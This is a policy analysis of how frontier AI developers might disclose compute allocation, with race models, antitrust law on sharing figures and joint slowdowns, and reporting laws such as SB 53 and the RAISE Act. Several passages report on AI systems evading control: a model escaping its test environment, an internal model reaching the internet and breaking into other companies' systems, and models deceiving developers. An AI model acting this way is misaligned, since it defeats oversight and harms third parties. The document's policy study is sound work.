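They list misclassification among the problems that worry them most, and note that it can happen without deliberate deception. Once the published share for safety becomes a target, a manager has a reason to describe a borderline project as safety work, and may sincerely believe it. Delaying publication would give an auditor more time to find such cases. It would also give the developer more time to revise its labels after seeing the resulting total, unless staff had to classify each job when they started it.

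### Where extra safety compute comes from

Even a well-defined safety share doesn't show what the compute would otherwise have been used for, and that affects what it achieves. Gan models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If extra compute for safety comes from customers, they get less service, but more capable models arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, those models arrive later, so safety researchers have more time to learn before each one appears. The developer also spends longer at each level of capability, with whatever danger that level carries, and customers wait longer for better models.

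In Gan's main scenario, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 25% more than moving it from customers. This figure depends on assumed probabilities of disaster, so it is not a forecast. But the source of the compute does matter, and readers can't tell what it was if a developer publishes only its safety share. The first row below uses Gan's starting allocation, and the other rows show three changes a developer could make.

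| Allocation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 9% |
| Five points moved from customers to safety | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| Five points moved from capability research to safety | 45% | 10% | 45% | 10% | 18% |
| Ten points moved from capability research to customers | 40% | 5% | 55% | 5% | 11% |

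Moving five points from customers looks almost identical to moving five points from capability research if a reader sees only the safety share, but taking compute from customers does not slow capability research. In the last row, safety research receives no extra compute, yet its share of R&D compute rises from 9% to 11% because capability research has shrunk. Anthropic's 6% is the same kind of share, so a later rise could mean more safety research, less capability research or both.

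Readers also need to know what shares of a developer's compute go to capability research and to serving customers. There is a stronger case for briefly delaying these figures than the safety share, because competitors could learn from them how hard the developer is pushing its next model and how much capacity it has left to sell. A developer could publish safety's share of its total compute immediately and the other two shares a few weeks later. Until then, readers would know how much compute went to safety, but not whether it had been taken from capability research or from customers.

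## Whether disclosure speeds up a race or helps rivals collude

Publishing these figures can harm the public as well as the developer. A developer that sees a rival close behind may cut its safety work to stay ahead. Seeing one another's capacity may also make it easier for developers to hold back supply and keep prices high. If delaying disclosure reduced these risks, it would also benefit the public.

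### A race in which teams give up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

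A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, the teams are usually too far apart in capability for a cut in safety to change which one is ahead.

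Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same level of safety, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if it exceeds 1.

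If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can take more precautions because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks to improve their chances.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected gain is then also about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected gain is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With a gap of 0.3 and the greatest enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

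The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest setting, but it is hardly possible now. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to it, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now know a good deal about their own progress, so disclosure would make private knowledge public.

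Moving from private to public knowledge of capability makes the race more dangerous in some rows and less dangerous in another. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. When teams know everyone's capability, two strong teams with similar capability will also skimp on safety. Public knowledge is safer when enmity is lower and the range of capability is narrow.

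### Races that a small lead does not decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and gave state i a chance of winning of

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

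where k is capability minus safety and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the odds of winning. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier once decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6.

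Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into progress. Larger versions of today's models fit that description fairly well. But several developers sell successful models, so being slightly behind has not so far meant losing everything. Decisiveness would rise if a small lead began to compound, for example because the best model speeds up work on its successor.

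They also considered a race in which the loser's precautions matter too, because both sides run risky tests. Each side then takes fewer precautions, since it bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other side. This version seems closer to AI, where a developer in third place can still lose control of a model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower then prioritised a satellite programme he had neglected. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and did not set off a comparable race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen after the fact, and South Africa's neighbours might not have been able to race even if they had known about its programme.

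### Openness about code and openness about compute

Disclosure also makes a race closer if it helps the laggard catch up, an effect neither model includes. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers this the main danger of publishing source code and scientific methods. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier.

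In a close race the leader may be unable to pause for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful rival. A narrow lead also makes it harder to adopt precautions that make a model slower or less capable.

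Publishing a compute total falls under what Bostrom calls openness about capabilities, since a rival cannot run the figure as it could run code. His verdict on this kind of openness is mixed, because governments and the public can prepare better if they know what is coming, but in some theoretical models it makes competitors race harder. He is much more favourable to openness about safety techniques, as long as little else leaks out with them, and to openness about a developer's goals and governance, which can build trust.

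A published safety share is hard to place in this scheme because it could either slow competitors down or speed them up. A high share might reassure competitors and make them feel less pressure to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, a runner-up that sees the leader taking more precautions than Δ/e has an opportunity to overtake it. Which reaction is more likely depends on enmity and on whether the safety work slows the leader down.

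### What a lag does to a race

Neither model includes delayed information. Armstrong and colleagues mention that knowledge of capability could be made "uncertain and fuzzy" but do not work out the result. A disclosure lag has roughly that effect, since it leaves developers less certain of their relative positions without hiding them completely.

How much a delay obscures which developer is ahead depends on how close they are. Suppose, as in the earlier model of old figures, that each developer's compute strays from its trend by about 0.3 a year on the logarithmic scale. Suppose also that two developers have the same expected growth and independent deviations. The table shows the chance that the developer with the lower published figure has since moved ahead.

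| Leader's published advantage | Figures 45 days old | 6 months old | 1 year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more compute | 11% | 27% | 33% |
| Twice as much compute | Under 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A lag of six months or more therefore leaves real doubt about who is winning a close race, while a wide lead stays visible. This combination is good in these models because a developer that is far behind still sees little point in gambling, and developers that are nearly level cannot calculate exactly how much safety they must give up to win.

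The argument used for uninformed teams gives a rough estimate of how much blurring helps. Suppose two teams each believe the gap between them is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of τ. They choose a safety level of about 1.25τ/e. With e = 1, safety is 0 if both know they are exactly level, about 0.13 if τ is 0.1, and about 0.38 if τ is 0.3, which still leaves a 62% chance of disaster. The calculation also ignores what each team knows about its own latest progress.

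The effect may be smaller in practice. The race models are about capability, and compute is only one ingredient of it. Rivals can also test a competitor's AI systems on the day they are released, so delaying compute figures would only partly obscure its capability. And if developers already race as fast as their money and chips allow, publishing the figures would do little to speed them up.

### Overestimated rivals

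Secrecy can make a race worse by letting competitors overestimate their opponents. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40, learned that the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. An accurate count would have corrected an error that large even if it came a year or two late.

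The United States kept building such missiles after it discovered the mistake, however, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, four years later. Programmes acquire contracts, staff and political support that outlast the original reason for them. AI developers that sign ten-year compute contracts because they overestimate a rival may find it equally hard to reverse course.

Developers also have a reason to exaggerate, because large numbers impress investors and customers. OpenAI's figure of 10 gigawatts included contracted capacity, so a competitor that took it for running capacity would have badly overestimated what OpenAI had. Regularly published figures for running capacity would prevent that mistake, even with a lag of several months.

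Visible figures matter even more if developers want to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A developer under such pressure will want evidence that its rivals have slowed too. Armstrong and colleagues, who argue for secrecy, admit in a footnote that it can hinder the trust needed for cooperation.

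Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a joint slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that developers could limit training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could not check each other's compliance with a limit on training compute without knowing how each one allocates its chips, which is also the information that competition authorities least want rivals to share.

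### Why authorities object when rivals exchange figures

Suppose three developers sell most of the AI that businesses use, and each must decide whether to build another gigawatt of capacity for customers. If none knows the others' plans, each has reason to build for fear of losing customers, and prices fall. If they share their plans and see that nobody is building, all three can hold back and keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Companies that do have a secret agreement can use the same information to catch a member that cheats.

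Competition authorities worry most about rivals sharing current or planned prices, output, capacity and investment. Old data are less useful for collusion because a competitor may have changed its prices or plans since. Aggregated data hide each company's actions, so a cartel cannot tell which member to punish for breaking its agreement.

From the 1990s until 2023, US companies had a rule of thumb for how old and how aggregated shared data should be. In policy statements on health care, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge surveys of prices or wages that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five providers, none accounting for more than 25% of it, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's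 figures. Companies in other industries came to rely on the same thresholds.

Frontier AI developers would have struggled to meet these conditions. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the combined compute of the five developers discussed earlier, and Google DeepMind had about 26%. A total for all five would therefore have failed the 25% test, however old the data were. To pass, the survey would have needed more contributors, with a combined total of at least 0.83 million H100-equivalents. This is only an analogy, because the statements dealt with prices and wages, not computing capacity.

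The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make historical data valuable to competitors. Her argument fits the earlier calculation, in which a six-month-old compute figure halved a rival's error.

No general test has replaced the three-month rule, and the agencies now judge exchanges case by case. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A settlement that the Department of Justice proposed in November 2025 suggests a stricter view of how old shared data should be. It would allow RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, to train its models on competing landlords' non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The terms would bind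 only RealPage.

The European Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, revised in 2023, set no fixed age at which data become historic, because that depends on the market, including how stable and transparent it is. The Commission regards an exchange of information about current or future capacity between competitors as so likely to harm competition that it may not need to prove any actual effect. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that the Commission does not need to find a formal agreement either, since a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough.

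The Commission's approach doesn't suit purchase commitments well. A developer's commitments for 2028 describe future capacity even if they are a year old when a rival sees them. This makes late commitment figures useful for collusion as well as forecasting, and a lag counted from the end of the reference period does little to reduce the risk of collusion. Figures for past compute spending raise less concern.

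### Public figures and private exchanges

Publishing a figure is usually much safer for a developer under competition law than sending it privately to rivals. Customers can use a public figure to find a supplier with spare capacity, and newcomers can use it to see where there is a shortage. A private exchange informs only the competitors. Developers also have reasons to publish other than informing rivals, and securities law requires listed companies to do so.

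Recent US cases on pricing software depend on a similar distinction. Mayer Brown reports that two federal appeals courts asked whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A claim could proceed if it did, but not if the software processed each client's data separately. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) adds that another claim survived partly because of allegations about non-public data. Sharing information through a third party doesn't remove the legal risk. In February 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into hotel chains that it suspects of sharing information through the same data company.

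Publication is not a complete safeguard against collusion, because companies can use public statements to make offers to one another. If a developer announced that it would build no new data centres next year provided its competitors did the same, it would be inviting them to coordinate, even though the announcement was public. A report on last quarter's compute, published on a fixed date whatever rivals do, contains no such invitation. The fixed schedule helps because it stops the developer from choosing when to send a signal.

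### The antitrust status of a joint slowdown

An agreement to slow AI development raises a different legal question from exchanging figures. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

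A joint slowdown could look like a limit on output under antitrust law, and safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the form of an agreement matters a great deal. Developers that promise to slow down together face much more legal risk than those that invest jointly in safety research and set their own timetables.

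Lawyers disagree about how a court would see an agreement to slow AI development. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down instead of safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, so such agreements help competition. Cooperation that begins legitimately can still break the law. European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology but then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

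Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports.

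On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep out newcomers while an exemption would free established companies from competing with one another.

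Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, and Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these statements, notes that the Department of Justice was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can already ask the department to review a planned collaboration.

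The precedent that officials favour doesn't help much with compute. In 2014 the agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software, which they distinguished from information about prices, output, costs and business plans. A table of how many chips a developer will devote to training next quarter is a business plan, whereas a warning that a model has learned to escape its test environment is more like an attack signature.

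Within a week of Amodei's essay, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed class of all paying users, claiming that an agreement to slow progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. According to The Korea Times, most of their evidence of coordination is public: the July statement, Amodei's essay, and the replies that the other companies' leaders posted the same day. The case could therefore test how far public statements count as an agreement.

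The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their view, a law requiring companies to publish compute figures would be acceptable, but a private agreement to exchange those figures in order to slow down would not.

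Developers nevertheless kept seeking protection. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. On the same day, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". The matter remained unsettled in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

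### Old data for competition, fresh data for verification

Suppose developers obtained permission to limit capability research to 40% of their compute, and one of them secretly used 60% from the first day of a reporting period. It would be doing research 1.5 times as fast as the agreement allowed. The table shows the longest time it could continue before its rivals saw the first report, and how much extra research it would have done by then.

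| Reporting schedule | Time until the first report (days) | Extra research (days' work at the agreed rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly, no lag | 14 | 7 |
| Quarterly, 45-day lag | 136 | 68 |
| Quarterly, three-month lag | 182 | 91 |
| Quarterly, one-year lag | 456 | 228 |

The old US rule required shared figures to be at least three months old, and the RealPage settlement requires them to be at least a year old. Either delay would let a developer that cheated gain months of progress, perhaps enough to finish a new model. A cautious developer that expected this would hesitate to join the agreement or would start cheating itself. Developers need recent figures for each named company to trust the limit, and a cartel needs the same kind of figures to enforce a limit on supply.

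Independent evaluators could ease the conflict by inspecting recent figures inside each developer and telling its rivals only whether it had kept to the limit, so that rivals never see one another's chip counts or plans. Holland & Knight point out that a developer can admit such evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, as Anthropic has committed to do. But this solves only the problem of exchanging data, and a court could still find the 40% limit itself illegal.

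## Delayed disclosure compared with immediate and confidential reporting

A disclosure scheme can delay the release of a figure, limit who sees it, or do both. Proposals for AI developers range from publishing compute spending every day to showing it only to an auditor. People can use a figure to prevent harm only if it reaches someone who can respond, so the shortest lag is not always the most useful.

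### Compute spending every day

A proposal on an online forum would require each large laboratory to publish audited figures for its total compute spending about once a day, divided between training and inference. Its author expects the first laboratory whose AI matches human abilities to gain a lasting lead, and to devote large amounts of compute to extending that lead while keeping it secret. Daily figures would reveal the increase in compute spending. Competitors would watch one another's figures out of self-interest and raise the alarm, so a government would need to do little more than punish executives who published false figures.

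Spending is easier to define and audit than risk. But long contracts fix much of a developer's bill in advance, so the total would barely change if the developer suddenly moved half its chips from serving customers to research. Reporting training and inference separately would reveal some of these shifts, but it could miss the one the author fears most, a developer using its best model to automate research. Because that model is already trained, the developer could report much of the work as inference, together with its service to customers.

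The author also has no plan for what should happen after the alarm. Rivals would probably notice it first, and in the race models discussed earlier, they might respond by speeding up.

### Reports every two weeks

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen suggested that developers report how they divide their compute about every two weeks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The developer logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or customer responsible, and details such as the code, data or model used. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent.
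2. The developer converts the chip-hours to a common unit, separates capability research from other work, and estimates how much compute sat idle because of spare machines, breakdowns or new equipment not yet in service.
3. It publishes the resulting shares with its methods, its conversion rates between chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

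Dean and Larsen want these reports to appear in documents where false statements have legal consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California requires developers to publish, then move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect that chief executives and boards worried about making false statements would order more internal checks.

Fortnightly reports would reveal the six-week surge in the earlier example, in which capability research rose from 50% to 80% of compute, before it ended. If the surge began on the first day of a reporting period, the next report would show 80% after two weeks. If it began halfway through a period, the first report would show an average of 65% after one week, and the second would show 80% after three. A quarterly report with a 45-day lag would come out after the surge had ended.

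Such reports would also help suppliers, because they include the share of compute that is idle. A supplier that sees a developer's idle share fall to zero knows it can ask for a higher price. The developer could reduce this risk by reporting idle compute and compute used to serve customers as a single figure in the fortnightly report, then publishing the two figures separately a quarter later.

Developers can game self-reported figures. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because the pressure to cheat would be strong. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but no developer has yet tried the method under such pressure.

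A method with an error of that size could be accurate enough to check a large slowdown but not to measure a small safety share. In their two example disclosures, capability research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. The two would be easy to tell apart even if the error were six percentage points of all compute. But in the example without a slowdown, only 4% of compute goes to research with little effect on capabilities, so the same error would make that figure useless.

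### Opening the research itself

*AI 2040*, a plan that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would let outsiders see much more than compute figures. It describes an agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI, and its preferred option is "total research transparency". According to a METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, this means roughly that everyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment that a researcher can run. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data would stay secret.

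The plan also discusses three options that are more restrictive. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a secure area with US and Chinese auditors, and the public would get redacted reports. "Algorithmic security" would also stop the researchers and auditors from leaving or sending information out, so everyone else would have to rely on the auditors' judgement. The last option is to ban research that needs large amounts of compute, which governments could enforce with compute declarations and inspections, without seeing anyone's methods.

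The plan guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency, and 14% under algorithmic security. It still favors total transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than leaks. At present, the technical experts with the latest information work for the companies that governments would be regulating. Publication would let anyone check the evidence. It would also give companies less to gain from racing to discover a new method, since competitors would see it immediately.

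One objection to immediate publication is that companies would lose most of what makes their research profitable. They might also avoid tests with potentially embarrassing results if they could not keep those results private. A one-year delay would preserve much of the commercial reward, but outsiders could no longer check a developer's safety argument before the developer acted on it. Publishing a compute total a year late would do much less harm.

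The AI Futures Project has also made more modest proposals for the United States alone. One option in its *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to use at least, say, 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors with extensive internal access would check these shares, so the public would need to know only whether a developer had complied.

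The same option avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety research. Developers would publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute, so any capability research they did with it would help their competitors as much as themselves. The AI Futures Project would start with a low minimum, perhaps 5%, so that companies would do little harm even if they effectively used it all for capability research. It would let them keep some code private, because too much openness could make the safety research less useful. For example, a company might avoid testing its real production code if it had to publish the code afterwards.

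Another option would ban developers from using a model for AI research until about nine months after they finished training it. Today they can use it immediately. The ban would make a disclosure lag less harmful. If a developer finished training a model on 1 July, a quarterly report with a 45-day lag would come out on 14 November, about four and a half months before the developer could use the model to speed up its research.

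### Notice before training begins

Developers can also disclose their plans before the reporting period begins. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also promised to be open about how they did so, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases they would give the details to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

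Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists information that developers could share about a large training run. The list includes the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, the model's expected abilities, the location and capacity of the computing clusters, which evaluators will test the model, and how long they will have.

If developers share several of these figures, outsiders can check them against one another. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at a third of their rated speed perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, as calculated earlier. If a developer announced that cluster and duration but only 10^26 operations, a regulator would have reason to ask what else the chips were doing. Belfield suggests extending the comparison to the amount of training data and the predicted capability, since known relationships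 link all four.

Advance notice also gives people time to prepare. Evaluators can reserve staff for when training ends, and government security agencies can help protect the cluster. Belfield adds that schools, universities and job centres could plan ahead, which is an argument for telling the public too.

A competitor could use the same dates to bring forward its own release. Belfield acknowledges this risk and leaves companies and governments to weigh it against the benefit, but delaying public disclosure could resolve much of the conflict. If a training run lasted from 1 July to 28 September, the developer could tell the government and evaluators in June and the public in October. The government and evaluators could then prepare tests in time, and rivals would have three months less to react. Schools and job centres would lose the early warning, but they could still start preparing before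 the model's release if testing took several more weeks.

Belfield is more definite about security. A company could tell the public whether it considers its protections good enough to meet its promises, and give the details only to governments. Belfield thinks hiding a cluster's location may soon be pointless, because satellite images can show a one-gigawatt site's power supply, and a site that large is economical only for training the largest models.

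### Detailed reports for regulators and summaries for the public

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose giving the public a high-level report and giving regulators and independent evaluators the sensitive details. Their proposal covers models that do important work inside a developer, such as AI research or producing training data, whether or not customers can also use them.

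They explicitly propose a delay only for information about model families, such as whether an internal model is a modified version of one on sale. Developers would tell auditors and regulators first and the public "after a short delay". This information could reveal a new training run well before the model's release, so its commercial value falls sharply after that.

Charnock and colleagues propose protecting information about compute allocation by publishing coarser figures. For example, developers could disclose the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. They could also publish normalised figures or broad summaries. If a figure can't be summarised safely, or if publishing it might provoke a race, developers would share it only with regulators or with outsiders who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

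Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they used their internal models. A one-month average published every 90 days leaves about 60 days uncovered, so a six-week surge could fall entirely within the gap. The duty to report significant changes might cover it, but Charnock and colleagues leave the definition of a significant change to later work. Publishing all three monthly averages would close the gap without revealing any weekly figures.

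Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not accept their whole list, and pick out four disclosures that offer the most benefit for the least burden and risk. These cover the behaviour that developers monitor, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, the safety measures in place, and how much human experts review changes to training. None of the four is a compute figure, so a regulator that adopted only these would learn more about how a developer controls its models than about how fast it is working.

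The Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation in Washington, proposes more public disclosure but fewer requirements. In 2026 it urged developers to publish how they divide their compute between the stages of training, other research and serving customers, and how much goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. It considers the commercial risk manageable because most leading companies already understand the general technical trends, and it believes the public interest in automated research outweighs the sensitivity of company figures. It would exempt some cutting-edge discoveries.

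IFP nevertheless opposes a legal duty to publish this information. It wants the law to require disclosure about risk management, serious incidents and the principles developers train their models to follow. Disclosure of compute would remain voluntary, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index found in 2025 that the companies with the most compute had volunteered the least. IFP hopes employees and industry bodies will press for more openness. Their pressure could change this, but they could not force an unwilling company to publish.

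Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), takes a similar approach. It suggests that the law might apply to developers that spend about $1 billion a year on R&D or capital investment. A company would have to know its spending to tell whether the law covered it, but it would publish a safety framework and its test results, not the spending itself.

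### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators broad access to internal data. Unlike readers of a delayed public report, these evaluators could look at last week's compute logs and ask why a number had changed.

Charnock and colleagues describe cases in which confidential access was useful. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Publishing the weaknesses immediately could have helped attackers.

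Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, but the process was less satisfactory. According to Planned Obsolescence, the evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to the risk that models would act against their developers' wishes. They could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for several months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many considerations that the group had missed.

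Compute allocation should be easier to handle, because evaluators and developers could agree on a standard table before the work began. The table would still need explaining, and a small group could misread it. A later public release would let other experts correct such mistakes, so delayed disclosure is still needed even with fast confidential access.

Evaluators also have limited power to act on what they find. They can warn the developer and, subject to redactions, the public, but they cannot order the developer to move chips from research to customers. IFP would also place government staff inside the companies, drawn from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official. Warnings would then reach the government sooner, but officials would still need legal authority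 to do more than persuade.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers must report, but does not require them to report compute spending or allocation. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

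These large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law therefore sets a default reporting interval but no maximum delay between an assessment and its summary. A summary sent on 30 September could cover an assessment from early July, and by then the developer might be using a newer model.

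The public has no right to see the summaries, even years later, because they are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on serious incidents, using only anonymous, combined information. The law does not authorise the office to stop a training run, so a worrying summary might lead to little more than a discussion.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow in that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. IFP argues that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems.

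SB 53 lets developers leave trade secrets, security details and some other information out of published documents. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version would make it easy to release later, but the law sets no date for doing so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must give the state confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

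According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have shown the public a redacted safety plan and given the state's attorney general access to the complete one. Under the final version, a new office receives developers' safety reports instead. Neither version would release the redacted parts after a set time.

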